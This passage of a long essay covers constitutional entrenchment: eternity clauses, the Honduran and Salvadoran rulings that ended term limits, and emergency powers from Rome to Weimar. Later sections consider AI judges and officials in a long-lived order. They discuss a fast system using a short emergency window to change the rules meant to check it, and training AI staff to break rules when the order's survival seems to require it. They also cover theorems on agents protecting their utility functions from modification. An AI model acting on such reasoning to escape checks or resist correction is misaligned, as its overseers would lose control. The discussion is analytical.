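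- Inclusion, meaning that many groups take part in writing the constitution and in political life afterwards. *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, by Ginsburg and Melton, explains that such groups may join together to enforce it when somebody threatens it.
- Flexibility, meaning that people can adjust the constitution as circumstances change. If they can't, they have to replace it. Reinterpretation by courts counts as adjustment, as well as formal amendment.
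- Detail. This is surprising, because a detailed text goes out of date sooner. One explanation is that bargaining over details gives each side a stake in the result and makes violations easier to spot.

The American constitution is the oldest written national constitution still in force, yet it has none of the three. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) quotes the two professors describing the American constitution, then 225 years old, as the work of a small group who ignored their mandate, with little detail and an amendment procedure that is exceedingly hard to use. (Norway's foreign ministry fully funded the programme that published their paper on Norway.) American judges may have supplied the missing flexibility. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) describes the constitution as now widely regarded as virtually impossible to amend, which leaves courts to fit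 it to new cases.

These figures also measure only whether a constitution is still in force, while the founder of a change-proof order would want its original aims to last too. The American constitution of 1788 protected the slave trade from any amendment before 1808. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any future amendment allowing Congress to interfere with slavery in the states. The Civil War intervened before enough states ratified it. Another amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and the constitution survived partly because it lost something that some of its founders had insisted on.

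### What the correlations can show

A calm country may find it easy both to agree on a flexible constitution and to keep it. Suppose that constitutions last 40 years in 100 calm countries and 10 years in 100 turbulent ones, whatever their amendment rule. If 80 of the calm countries and 20 of the turbulent ones choose a flexible rule, flexible constitutions will last 34 years on average and rigid ones 16, even though flexibility has no effect.

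The causation can also run in the other direction. A constitution that survives for a century has time to accumulate amendments and detail, and people are more likely to defend one that has lasted that long. Researchers can adjust for wealth, war and past instability, but not for everything that makes a country stable. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) acknowledges in its conclusion that constitutional lifespans have many causes, some beyond anyone's control.

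Selection bias probably makes eternity clauses look worse than they are, because drafters tend to write them after a dictatorship, when the danger of another is high. A high failure rate would therefore not establish that the clauses do harm, just as a high death rate in hospitals doesn't establish that hospitals kill people.

Two of the three researchers later questioned how much the formal procedure matters. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), by Ginsburg and Melton, found that a country's amendment culture predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. They define amendment culture as shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, whatever the proposal, but measure it by how often the country amended its previous constitution. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the American score oddly rests on eight years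 in the 1780s, because the United States has had only one earlier constitution, the Articles of Confederation, and never amended it.

The political scientist George Tsebelis replies that studies finding no effect of amendment rules use the wrong variables and methods. He has built an index of constitutional rigidity for 94 democracies, based on how many separate actors have to agree to a change. He argues that strict rules can prevent amendments, but that countries with lax rules should differ widely in how often they amend, since lax rules allow changes that people may not want. An average conceals this variation. His chapter *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* adds that amendments become more frequent and more significant when the actors' preferences are close together. An apparent culture of amendment may therefore partly reflect agreement among those actors.

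Both sides can be right about an order with an eternity clause. The clause can reliably stop politicians who accept that it binds them, but its strength depends on why they accept it.

### Honduras in 2015

Few constitutions have protected a rule as heavily as the Honduran constitution of 1982 protected its ban on presidential re-election. Article 239 barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again. Anyone who broke this rule or proposed changing it would immediately lose their post and be disqualified from public office for ten years. Article 42 took citizenship from people who promoted re-election, and Article 374 made the ban unamendable. Under the criminal code, a former president who tried to return to office faced six to ten years in prison.

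Unamendable provisions in the Honduran constitution helped to bring down President Manuel Zelaya in 2009. He wanted a referendum on calling an assembly to write a new constitution, and his opponents used the ban on amending those provisions as their legal ground for removing him (Marsteintredet 2015, *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*).

Six years later, some of the same political forces sought to end Honduras's ban on presidential re-election. Fifteen members of Congress, almost all from the governing National Party, and a former president, Rafael Callejas, asked the Supreme Court's five-member Constitutional Chamber to set it aside. On 22 April 2015 all five judges agreed. They reasoned that punishing people for advocating re-election violated freedom of speech, and that the ban restricted the human right to stand for office and to choose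 a candidate. Such a restriction could be valid if society needed it, but the judges thought Honduras no longer did, as it once had, because power had changed hands without interruption since 1982. The ruling left Article 239, which contained the ban, without effect, so Article 374, which forbade amending the ban, could no longer preserve it.

Landau and Sheppard, who had advised the country's truth commission on constitutional questions, object to nearly every step of the ruling in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* (2015). They argue that the free speech argument does not support striking down the ban itself, and that the claim that the danger had passed is hard to defend six years after a crisis over that rule. They also note that the judges struck down part of the original constitution using a doctrine like India's, which courts developed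 to protect an original constitution from later amendments.

Who the judges were probably mattered more than their reasoning. In late 2012 Congress had illegally removed four of the chamber's five members and chosen their replacements. According to Fox News' *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban*, one judge reversed his vote later the same day, but Landau and Sheppard report that the other judges would not allow the change. A single dissent would have sent the case to the full Supreme Court.

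President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in November 2017. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that there is no human right to indefinite re-election, but the Honduran ruling that had allowed him to run again survived. Mendoza (2026) observes in *La herencia de JOH* that nobody has changed a word of the 1982 constitution. Its text still bans re-election, and any politician could use the ruling to run again.

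### El Salvador, 2021 to 2025

El Salvador's constitution of 1983 restrained presidents through six provisions. Article 152 barred candidates who had been president in "the immediately preceding period". Article 88 even obliged citizens to rebel if anyone violated the principle that the presidency must change hands. Article 248 forbade amending the articles on that principle, but it did not forbid amending Article 248 itself.

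*From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo 2025) describes how El Salvador's Legislative Assembly, which supported President Nayib Bukele, dismissed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber on 1 May 2021 and appointed new ones the same day, without the selection procedure that the constitution required. Four months later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run again.

The Sala de lo Constitucional's *Pérdida de derechos de ciudadanía* (2021) arose from a citizen's request to strip a woman of her political rights for supporting re-election in a newspaper interview. The judges dismissed the case for lack of evidence, but also reinterpreted Article 152. They noted that it restricts who may be a candidate, not who may be president, and concluded that the "preceding period" must be the one before the term in which the person is campaigning. On this reading, a president can run for a second consecutive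 term but not a third.

In 2014, the court had read the same words as requiring a president to wait two full terms. The new judges said they were departing from that reading because the earlier court had made a mistake and the court's membership had completely changed. They cited a precedent under which new membership is a valid ground for abandoning an earlier ruling. They also wrote that the court must adapt the constitution's "immovable" text to the people's present will, and that tying people to the needs of 20, 30 or 40 years ago is an excessive restriction. This theory of interpretation was very useful to the Assembly that had appointed them.

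After Bukele won again in 2024, the ruling still barred a third consecutive term. In April 2024 the Assembly approved a faster way to amend the constitution. A deputy behind the change described it as "adding one more lock", according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency* (2024). The next Assembly ratified it in January 2025 by 57 votes to 3. The governing party said the country needed tools to face a rapidly changing world, according to El Salvador Now's *El Salvador Congress ratifies reform for fast track changes to Constitution* (2025). The Assembly that approves an amendment can now also ratify it, with the votes of three-quarters of its members (Asamblea Legislativa, 2026). Before the change, voters could elect a different Assembly between the two votes.

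The amended Article 248 still protected the rules on presidential succession, but on 31 July 2025 the Assembly changed them in 3 hours and 47 minutes, again by 57 votes to 3. It removed the limit on consecutive terms, lengthened each term from five years to six and abolished run-off elections. Olmedo argues that this violated a limit the same government had just chosen to keep. The Constitutional Chamber could have annulled the change, but the governing party had installed its judges.

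Salvadoran presidents had circumvented such a clause before. The 1886 constitution also made its ban on consecutive terms unamendable. In 1939 the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez had a new constitution written that kept the ban but exempted him "on this one occasion only". He arranged another exemption in 1944. His regime fell that year, and the country restored the 1886 constitution, including its eternity clause.

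Judges in Honduras in 2015 and El Salvador in 2021 changed the meaning of a protected rule without changing its text. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, notes that interpretation can often change a constitution more than formal amendment does. An eternity clause blocks only formal amendment, and it may push politicians towards the courts because they have no lawful alternative. Honduras's truth commission had recommended removing the country's unamendable clauses, partly because they seemed to block any lawful replacement of the constitution, and the Honduran judges cited that recommendation.

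### Whether an amendment clause can amend itself

In 1953 Denmark used an amendment procedure that required approval by 45% of all eligible voters to adopt a constitution that requires only 40%. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that such a change is logically puzzling. Suppose the clause in force is

(1) The constitution may be amended by procedure *P*, and by no other.

The legislature then uses *P* to replace it with

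(2) The constitution may be amended by procedure *Q*, and by no other.

Clause 2 is valid only because clause 1 authorised it, but the two contradict each other. Ross thought of legal validity as a kind of deduction, and a conclusion that follows from a consistent premise cannot contradict it. He inferred that an amendment clause cannot lawfully amend itself. To explain how Denmark nevertheless had a valid constitution, he proposed a deeper, unwritten rule: obey the authority that the clause names until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. No legal procedure can amend this rule.

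A simple reply is that the two clauses apply at different times. If clause 1 holds until the day of the change and clause 2 from then on, nobody has to accept both at once. The philosopher Peter Suber went further in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), pointing out that legal systems regularly amend their own amendment clauses and that officials and citizens accept the results. Suber argued that this acceptance makes the change lawful, and that law doesn't have to obey the rules of deduction.

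If an eternity clause protects a rule but not itself, a legislature can repeal the clause first and then the rule, and each step looks lawful. Suber built such a procedure into Nomic, a game he invented in which players move by proposing rule changes. Players can't amend an "immutable" rule, but they can vote unanimously to make it mutable and then amend it like any other. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* describes a similar gap in Israel, where changing one protected provision directly requires two-thirds of the legislature, but a simple majority can change the article that protects it.

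Portugal has used this route. Its 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, included collective ownership of the main means of production in a list of unamendable principles. In 1989, with the country in the European Community and its economy moving towards private ownership, parliament removed it from the list. Parliament treated collective ownership as a means that had stopped working, although the founders had protected it as if it were an end. Democratic elections and individual rights stayed on the list.

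A drafter can close the gap by listing the eternity clause among the provisions it protects. Germany's Article 79(3) does not list itself, but most German legal scholars regard it as protected anyway. Ross would have doubted that a clause can meaningfully refer to itself. On Suber's account, such a clause is valid, but only while people accept it. El Salvador's Assembly could have used the two-step route in January 2025, when it was already rewriting Article 248. It left the eternity clause in place and disregarded it six months later, which suggests that closing the gap would have made no difference there.

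### When the enforcer is an AI

What happened in Honduras and El Salvador depended on who enforced the rules. Politicians replaced the judges, and soldiers and officials went along with the result. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would give those jobs to AI systems that keep their original goals. If that works, an assembly could not replace the court with a friendlier one within a day, and no judge would treat a change of judges as a reason to change the law. This would remove the most common way eternity clauses fail.

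Somebody must still be able to repair, retrain and replace the AI judges, and would then be in the same position as the Salvadoran Assembly on 1 May 2021. The order could give that power to other AI systems, but those would need maintenance too. The procedure for maintaining judges would in effect be part of the amendment procedure, so the founders would have to protect it at least as strongly as the goals. El Salvador's constitution protected the term limit with an eternity clause, but not the procedure for choosing the judges who would interpret it.

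Even loyal judges have to interpret the rules. The Honduran judges argued that a restriction had served its purpose and that conditions had changed. Their argument was poor, but the same argument might be correct after a novel shock. If a solar storm cuts the satellite links that an order's decision rule relies on, a judge who cares about the rule's purpose will set it aside, while one who never accepts arguments from changed conditions will leave the order unable to act. The founders would need judges who can tell a real change in conditions from a pretext in untested situations. Restarting a stored judge protects against gradual drift in its values, but the judge still has to make that distinction.

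The American constitution has outlived nearly all others even though it is very hard to amend, and its judges have had to adapt it through inventive interpretation. The record of human constitutions may therefore overstate how well a rigid text would serve an order with perfectly obedient enforcers. Such a text would probably fail sooner if AI judges applied it literally. But giving them as much freedom as American judges have would also give them the power to amend it, even in ways its eternity clause forbade.

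AI judges would also disagree with each other less than human judges do. Three German judges dissented in 1970 and six Indian judges in 1973, and their opinions gave others a reason to reconsider the rulings. In Honduras, a single dissent sends a case to the full court. This rule is a simple safeguard against a bad reading of the constitution, and it failed in 2015 only because the other judges refused to count the dissent. In a court of identical AI copies given the same briefing, there might be no dissent to trigger such a rule.

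## Emergency powers as a route of constitutional change

An order may have the power to temporarily suspend even a rule that nobody may amend. This could suit a founder who fears both novel shocks and judges reinterpreting eternity clauses. The order would suspend the rule during the shock and restore it afterwards without changing its text. If suspensions reliably ended when shocks did, an order could survive many shocks without revising its rules.

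### Why constitutions contain exceptions

In the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli wrote about ancient Rome and argued that a republic with no lawful way to act quickly in danger must either keep its laws and be ruined or break them to survive. He added that breaking the laws for a good reason gets people used to breaking them for bad ones.

About 90% of countries now have emergency provisions in their constitutions, up from less than 60% in 1850, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of a 2024 book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. These provisions set out who may declare a state of emergency, on what grounds, and what extra powers the government then gets. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Seventeen countries have dropped their emergency provisions at some point, and all but Austria later restored them.

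Writers disagree about whether law can limit emergency powers. In 1689 the philosopher John Locke pointed out that legislatures meet too seldom and act too slowly for some dangers, and can't foresee every case. He therefore let the ruler act for the public good without legal permission, and sometimes against the law. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke thought that if a ruler abused this discretion, no judge on earth could settle the matter and the people could only resist.

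The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, argued in 1922 that a constitution can't define an emergency in advance, because an emergency is a case its rules did not anticipate. Somebody has to decide that an emergency exists, and Schmitt considered that person the real sovereign.

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* contrasts writers who want governments to act outside the law in a serious crisis with those who want to write emergency powers into the law and constrain them. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino 2004) distinguishes two legal designs. In the neo-Roman model, the constitution gives emergency powers to an executive, typically a president. In the legislative model, the legislature grants the powers, monitors their use, investigates abuses and decides whether to extend them.

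Schmitt was right that no list of emergencies can be complete, for the same reason that no planner can list its unknown unknowns. But a constitution can limit an emergency without describing it. A six-month limit applies equally to an invasion, a plague and something nobody has imagined. So does a rule that whoever declares the emergency may not use the emergency powers.

Modern constitutions use such limits less than one might expect. The table gives figures from the chapter by Bjørnskov and Voigt.

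| Provision | Earlier share of constitutions | Share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state may declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% |
| Somebody else must approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% |
| The emergency has a set term, which only the legislature can extend | 19% (1979) | 36% |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature during the emergency | 4% (1979) | 15% |

### The Roman dictatorship

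In the Roman Republic, two consuls elected for a year shared the highest office. In a crisis, the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator, who outranked both consuls. The consul could not name himself, so he had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real. The dictator served at most six months and had a stated task, such as fighting a particular war or holding an election. Custom required him to resign once he completed it. The Romans named about 90 dictators over three centuries, and in the traditional account none used the office to stay in power.

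The Romans stopped naming dictators after 202 BC. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title 120 years later, after a civil war in which both consuls died. While his army controlled Rome, an assembly passed a law that made him dictator, with no fixed term, to write laws and settle the constitution. He had thousands of opponents killed, rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate, and then resigned. Julius Caesar won another civil war and followed Sulla's precedent. He was dictator for 11 days in 49 BC, then received a term of about a year, then one of ten years, and became dictator for life in 44 BC. A group of senators killed him within weeks, but the Republic never recovered.

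Sulla had a new law passed that created an office with the familiar name of dictator but without the old limits. He also changed the purpose of the office from defending the existing constitution, as earlier dictators had done, to writing a new one.

An AI-managed order could enforce a six-month limit on emergency powers better than Rome could. It might, for example, give the emergency authority digital credentials that expire on a fixed date, regardless of what the army wants. This would protect the order only while nobody could issue a new kind of credential with no expiry date, much as Sulla took a new kind of dictatorship with no time limit.

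### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures were necessary if public order was seriously disturbed or in danger. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and property. He had to inform the Reichstag at once and withdraw any measure if it told him to. A further law was supposed to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

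Friedrich Ebert, the Weimar Republic's first president, used Article 48 more than 130 times in six years. At first he mostly used it against uprisings, but during the hyperinflation of 1923 he also used it for economic policy. The Republic and its constitution outlasted his presidency, so frequent use alone did not destroy them.

The decisive change came in July 1930, when the Reichstag rejected the government's budget measures and President Paul von Hindenburg imposed them by decree. The Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, as the constitution allowed, but Hindenburg used a separate power to dissolve the Reichstag the same day and issued a new version of the decree before the next election. In that election the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107. From then on, governments without a majority ruled largely by decree. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and 5 in 1932, while emergency decrees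 rose from 5 to about 60.

On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire gutted the Reichstag building, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending "until further notice" all seven of the rights that the Weimar constitution let him suspend in an emergency. The decree stayed in force until 1945. The police used it to arrest Communist deputies, whose absence helped Hitler pass the Enabling Act. That act had a four-year limit, but a Reichstag made up only of Nazis and their guests renewed it.

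The Weimar constitution let the Reichstag revoke emergency measures taken under Article 48, but it also let the president dissolve the Reichstag. West Germany closed this gap when it added emergency provisions to its Basic Law in 1968. During a state of defence, nobody may dissolve the parliament or impair the work of the constitutional court. No government has declared a state of defence, so the provisions remain untested.

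### How often emergencies go with democratic decline

Rome and Weimar are famous because they ended badly, so a broader sample is a better guide to the usual risk. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, so the estimate depends noticeably on the details of the analysis.

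Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes a study of 54 cases of substantial democratic decline or breakdown, identified from ratings by V-Dem, a project that draws on more than 3,000 country experts. The study compared times with and without an emergency, allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality. When a decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

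A 75% increase can still leave the risk small. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, the chance would be 3.5% in a year under emergency. The study's measures of emergency and democratic decline also overlap somewhat. An emergency government that jails its critics has already made the country less democratic, and the experts who rate the country know about the emergency.

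Bjørnskov and Voigt score constitutions' emergency provisions on six points, including how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. In one analysis, they compared deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, chiefly the power to suspend rights. Making an emergency easier to declare had no clear overall effect.

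This is the opposite of what such powers are for, but the powers may not have caused the deaths. The link was about as strong whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If the powers caused the deaths, the link should have been stronger during declared emergencies, when governments could lawfully use them. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may instead be worse governed in ways the analysis did not capture.

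Constitutional limits seem to have some influence. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, report signs that these limits constrain even governments that came to power in a military coup. But governments also break them. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13%) unlawful. Autocracies and governments that needed a second chamber's approval were more likely to break the rules.

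One explanation for the finding on second chambers is that stricter rules are easier to break, since a government with unlimited legal powers cannot act unlawfully. Results from the pandemic fit this explanation poorly. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more common among democracies, and that more permissive provisions raised the risk of them. The effect of any single safeguard apparently depends on the kind of crisis.

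### Whether emergencies cause the decline

A crisis can weaken democracy directly and can also lead a government to declare an emergency. Suppose that one year in five is a crisis year, and that the chance of democratic decline is 3% in crisis years and 1% in calm ones, whether or not the government declares an emergency. If governments declare emergencies in half of crisis years and a tenth of calm years, the chance of decline is about 2.1% in years with an emergency and 1.2% in the others. The risk is about 70% higher in emergency years, close to the published figures, even though emergencies have no effect in this example. Adjusting for wealth and inequality would not remove the difference.

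Democratic decline can also begin before an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how Viktor Orbán's government, which took office in Hungary in 2010, repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency provisions early in its dismantling of democratic checks. Hungary has been under successive states of emergency since 2015, over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and the government often used its emergency powers for unrelated purposes.

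The Turkish government had been tightening its control over courts and the media for years before the failed coup of 2016, and the state of emergency that followed gave it new powers. Within two years, it purged the civil service, judiciary and universities, closed media outlets, and replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one. Restrictions on political activity limited public debate about the constitutional change, which probably would not have passed as easily in normal conditions.

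On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated. The attempt collapsed overnight, and Yoon later lost his office.

The institute chose its five countries, which also include India and Venezuela, because their democracies had declined, so they show how emergencies can speed a decline but not how often this happens. The institute itself says the combination need not be fatal. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* also tentatively plays down emergency powers. It concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by building up the state's repressive machinery and encouraging a style of politics hostile to open competition.

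Lührmann and Rooney's comparison of emergency powers to a fever, which can be both a symptom of illness and a danger in itself, is probably the fairest reading. The histories are good evidence that emergency powers help leaders who already want to escape their limits, but weaker evidence that they corrupt governments that don't. If AI officials kept their founders' goals, much of the human record would therefore overstate the danger. The remaining risk would be that loyal officials declare emergencies by mistake or see no safe moment to end them.

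### Renewal by growing majorities

In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to ensure that emergency powers adopted after a terrorist attack would end. He expected that frightened politicians would otherwise restrict liberty permanently. The executive could act alone for one or two weeks. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with full access to government documents.

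Ackerman's scheme does not require anyone to predict how long a crisis will last. As fear fades, a smaller and smaller minority of legislators can end the emergency. He thought modern societies were too divided for 80% of legislators to keep agreeing for long, unless devastating attacks continued.

El Salvador is a severe test of Ackerman's thresholds. Its Legislative Assembly declared an emergency on 27 March 2022, after a surge of killings left more than 80 people dead, and has extended it every month since. Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports the 57th extension, which runs until 27 December 2026. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that the 56th passed with 57 votes. Ackerman's highest threshold would require 48 of the Assembly's 60 members. The news outlet Confidencial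 reported that an earlier extension also received 57 votes, without any debate.

El Salvador's state of emergency is popular, and gang violence has fallen markedly. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: El Salvador* (2026) also describes mass arbitrary detention, torture and enforced disappearances. The Assembly passed the 2025 constitutional amendments while the emergency was in force.

Ackerman's thresholds therefore fail when one party holds nearly all the seats, because it can reach 80% without its rivals' votes. Adrian Vermeule, another legal scholar, objects more generally in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006) that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. If fear makes legislators give up liberties, it could just as well make them give up the voting rule that protects those liberties.

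As a separate safeguard, some constitutions, including Brazil's and Portugal's, forbid amendments during certain emergencies, so a government must end the emergency before it can change the constitution. El Salvador's government had the votes to pass its amendments with or without an emergency, but this rule would have required Turkey's government to campaign for its new constitution under normal political conditions.

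Ackerman's scheme, which requires a larger majority each time emergency powers are renewed, can also end those powers too soon. After a super-eruption, an order might need to ration food for five years, but just over a fifth of the legislators could stop the rationing after the first few months. A founder has to include that failure in the hazard rate as well.

In an assembly of AI systems, the thresholds might have no effect. Suppose an assembly has 100 members, each with a 60% chance of wrongly favouring an extension. If they judge independently, a wrong extension has about a 97% chance of getting a simple majority but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting 80 votes. If they are copies of one system with the same briefing and always agree, the chance is 60% under either rule. For the thresholds to work, the order would need members that differ in design, training and sources of information.

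### Who declares the shock

In Rome, senators and consuls could all see whether an enemy army was approaching. In an AI-managed order, perhaps only one forecasting system could judge whether a threat was real, especially if the evidence was a faint pattern in data that no person could read. Whoever formally held the power to declare an emergency would then have little choice but to follow the forecast, which would make the system the sovereign in Schmitt's sense.

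Even an honest forecaster would make mistakes, and false alarms are hard to avoid when the events being forecast are rare. Suppose that a shock that requires suspending the rules comes once every thousand years, and that the forecaster recognises 99% of these shocks but also raises a false alarm in 1% of other years. About ten out of every eleven emergencies would be false alarms. Over a million years, the order would go through about 11,000 emergencies instead of about 1,000. To have an even chance of keeping its goals through all of them, it would need to hold the risk of losing them in each emergency to about 1 in 16,000. Without the false alarms, the limit would be about 1 in 1,400.

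A higher bar for declaring emergencies would reduce false alarms, but the order would miss more real shocks, especially novel ones, which look least like anything in its records.

Experience might not correct these mistakes. If the order declares an emergency and nothing terrible happens, the forecaster can conclude that the emergency measures worked. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If the order expects a region to rebel, and so cuts the region's communications and detains its leaders, it may provoke the rebellion.

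The Roman separation of roles would help here. One system could forecast, a differently built one could declare the emergency, and a third could use the powers, with no say over how long it kept them. The rules could also require the forecaster to name in advance signs that outsiders could check within a few months, such as failed harvests or dead satellites, and the emergency would lapse if they did not appear. This requirement would work for shocks with visible effects, but it would work badly for a threat known mainly from the forecaster's calculations, such as a predicted attack by an AI system that nobody else can detect.

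Separation slows the response, and the need for speed is the main reason for having emergency powers. If a hostile program can spread through the order's computers in minutes, the system that detects it may have to act before any other system has confirmed the danger. Ackerman addressed the same problem by allowing action without approval for a very short time. For machines, that might mean minutes instead of weeks, and an hour of unchecked power could be long enough for a fast system to change the rules meant to stop it.

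### An order with no exception clause

A founder worried that emergency powers could be used to change the constitution could leave them out. But if a solar storm then cut the satellite links that the order's decision rule relied on, the order would have to break the rule or stop governing, which is the choice Machiavelli described.

Human governments have often survived by breaking their own constitutional rules. In the spring of 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and navy without the approval of Congress, which holds that power under the Constitution but was not in session. In July he told Congress that he had trusted it to ratify his actions, and it did so in August. Some writers prefer this kind of open lawbreaking to an emergency clause, because the official has to ask for forgiveness and may not get it.

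This option depends on officials who are willing to disobey. If the loyal AI staff that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose never broke a basic rule, they would let the order fail in a case like Lincoln's. The founders could instead train them to break the rules when the order's survival required it. The order would then have emergency powers, but with no time limit, no separate body to declare the emergency, and no written conditions for their use.

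A written emergency clause with tight limits therefore seems safer than none, but it solves only part of the problem. Suspending a rule suits shocks that end, such as the loss of satellites that the order can replace. If a mathematical discovery permanently breaks the signature scheme that the basic rules require, the order can suspend the rule and use another scheme, but it can never safely restore the old one. It must then either change the rule or renew the emergency forever, which would let whoever controls the renewals govern.

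## Whether an order can revise its means and keep its ends

Once a discovery permanently breaks the signature scheme that an order's rules require, somebody has to write a new rule. A founder could plan for this by making only the ends permanent. Every law, plan and institution would count as a means, and AI systems loyal to the ends would replace any that a shock made obsolete. An order could then keep its ban on certain weapons for a million years while the inspectorates and codes that enforced it changed a thousand times.

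If an order can revise its means while keeping its ends, then the power to change its rules either cannot change what they protect or is harmless even if it can. This proposal has some mathematical support, because researchers have proved that a certain kind of agent would behave this way.

### Why a rational agent would keep its goals

A utility function scores each outcome by how good the agent considers it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the argument, gives the example of an AI that loves books and meets an arsonist who suggests it adopt the goal of burning them. The AI judges the suggestion by its present goal, so it would consider a future self that burned books terrible. But it would welcome a faster algorithm, which would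 help it serve that present goal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this into a theorem. At each step, their agent chooses an action and also the policy, or complete plan of action, that it will follow from the next step on. What they call a realistic agent values a choice *a* as

*Q*(*a*) = E[*u* + *γV*(*π*′)].

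Here E is the expected value, *u* is the utility of what happens next, *π*′ is the policy that the choice installs, and *V*(*π*′) is the expected utility of everything that follows from that policy. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later utility less weight. The agent calculates *V*(*π*′) with its present utility function, even if the choice would give its future self a different one.

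A policy that did worse in any situation that might arise would lower *V*(*π*′), so an agent that always makes the best choice would never install it. Everitt and colleagues repeated this reasoning step by step to prove that every later policy is as good as the first, judged by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent of this kind would not modify itself, but that proof assumes the agent makes a change only if it expects a strict improvement.

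The result depends on how the agent judges the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs, using the example of a chess-playing AI that discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Whether it foresees how a change would affect its later choices | What it does about the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Not necessarily | Gives every outcome the top score and stops caring about chess |
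| Ignorant | Its present one | No | Is indifferent, and may ruin itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Leaves its goal alone, because its future self would win fewer games |

If a rule allowed only one design of granary and mould threatened that design, a realistic AI whose end was to keep people fed would abolish the rule, but it would not redefine spoiled grain as food.

### What the proof assumes

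The theorem requires an agent that always makes the best choice and understands what each change to itself would do. It also assumes that the designers wrote the right utility function and that self-modification affects the world only through the agent's later actions.

The guarantee weakens considerably if the agent's choices are only nearly perfect. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose initial plan falls short of the best possible one by at most *ε* in discounted utility. By step *t*, its expected loss of future utility can reach

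min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*)),

where the second term is all the utility there is to lose. Suppose each step is a year, *γ* is 0.99 and *ε* is 0.01. The most the agent could lose is 100, so its plan is within one part in 10,000 of perfect. Yet the plan could include abandoning the goal completely after about 917 years, because a loss of 100 that far ahead counts as only 0.01 today. Making the plan a million times more accurate would postpone the danger only to about year 2,300. The reason is a logarithm like the one that limits weather forecasts.

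This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that such agents need not do so badly. They also found that slightly inaccurate beliefs about the world, or a slightly wrong utility function, do not cause growing losses if the agent still chooses perfectly given its beliefs and utility function. Discounting the future less would also help. With *γ* at 0.999999, the first term in the formula grows only 2.7-fold in a million years. But the AI would have to give substantial weight to consequences hundreds of thousands of years away, which nobody can forecast for a society.

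Rivals can also give a rational agent a reason to change its goals. For example, it might deter attackers by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and letting them inspect the function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that such changes make sense when the agent cares how others treat it, others can at least partly observe its goals, and the change serves its old goals better than keeping them would. They think competition among many evenly matched AI systems could leave almost nothing of the original goal. An agent far more powerful than all others has no such reason to change. The uncontested power that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine would therefore protect an order's ends as well as its territory, at least until it met an equal, such as an alien civilisation.

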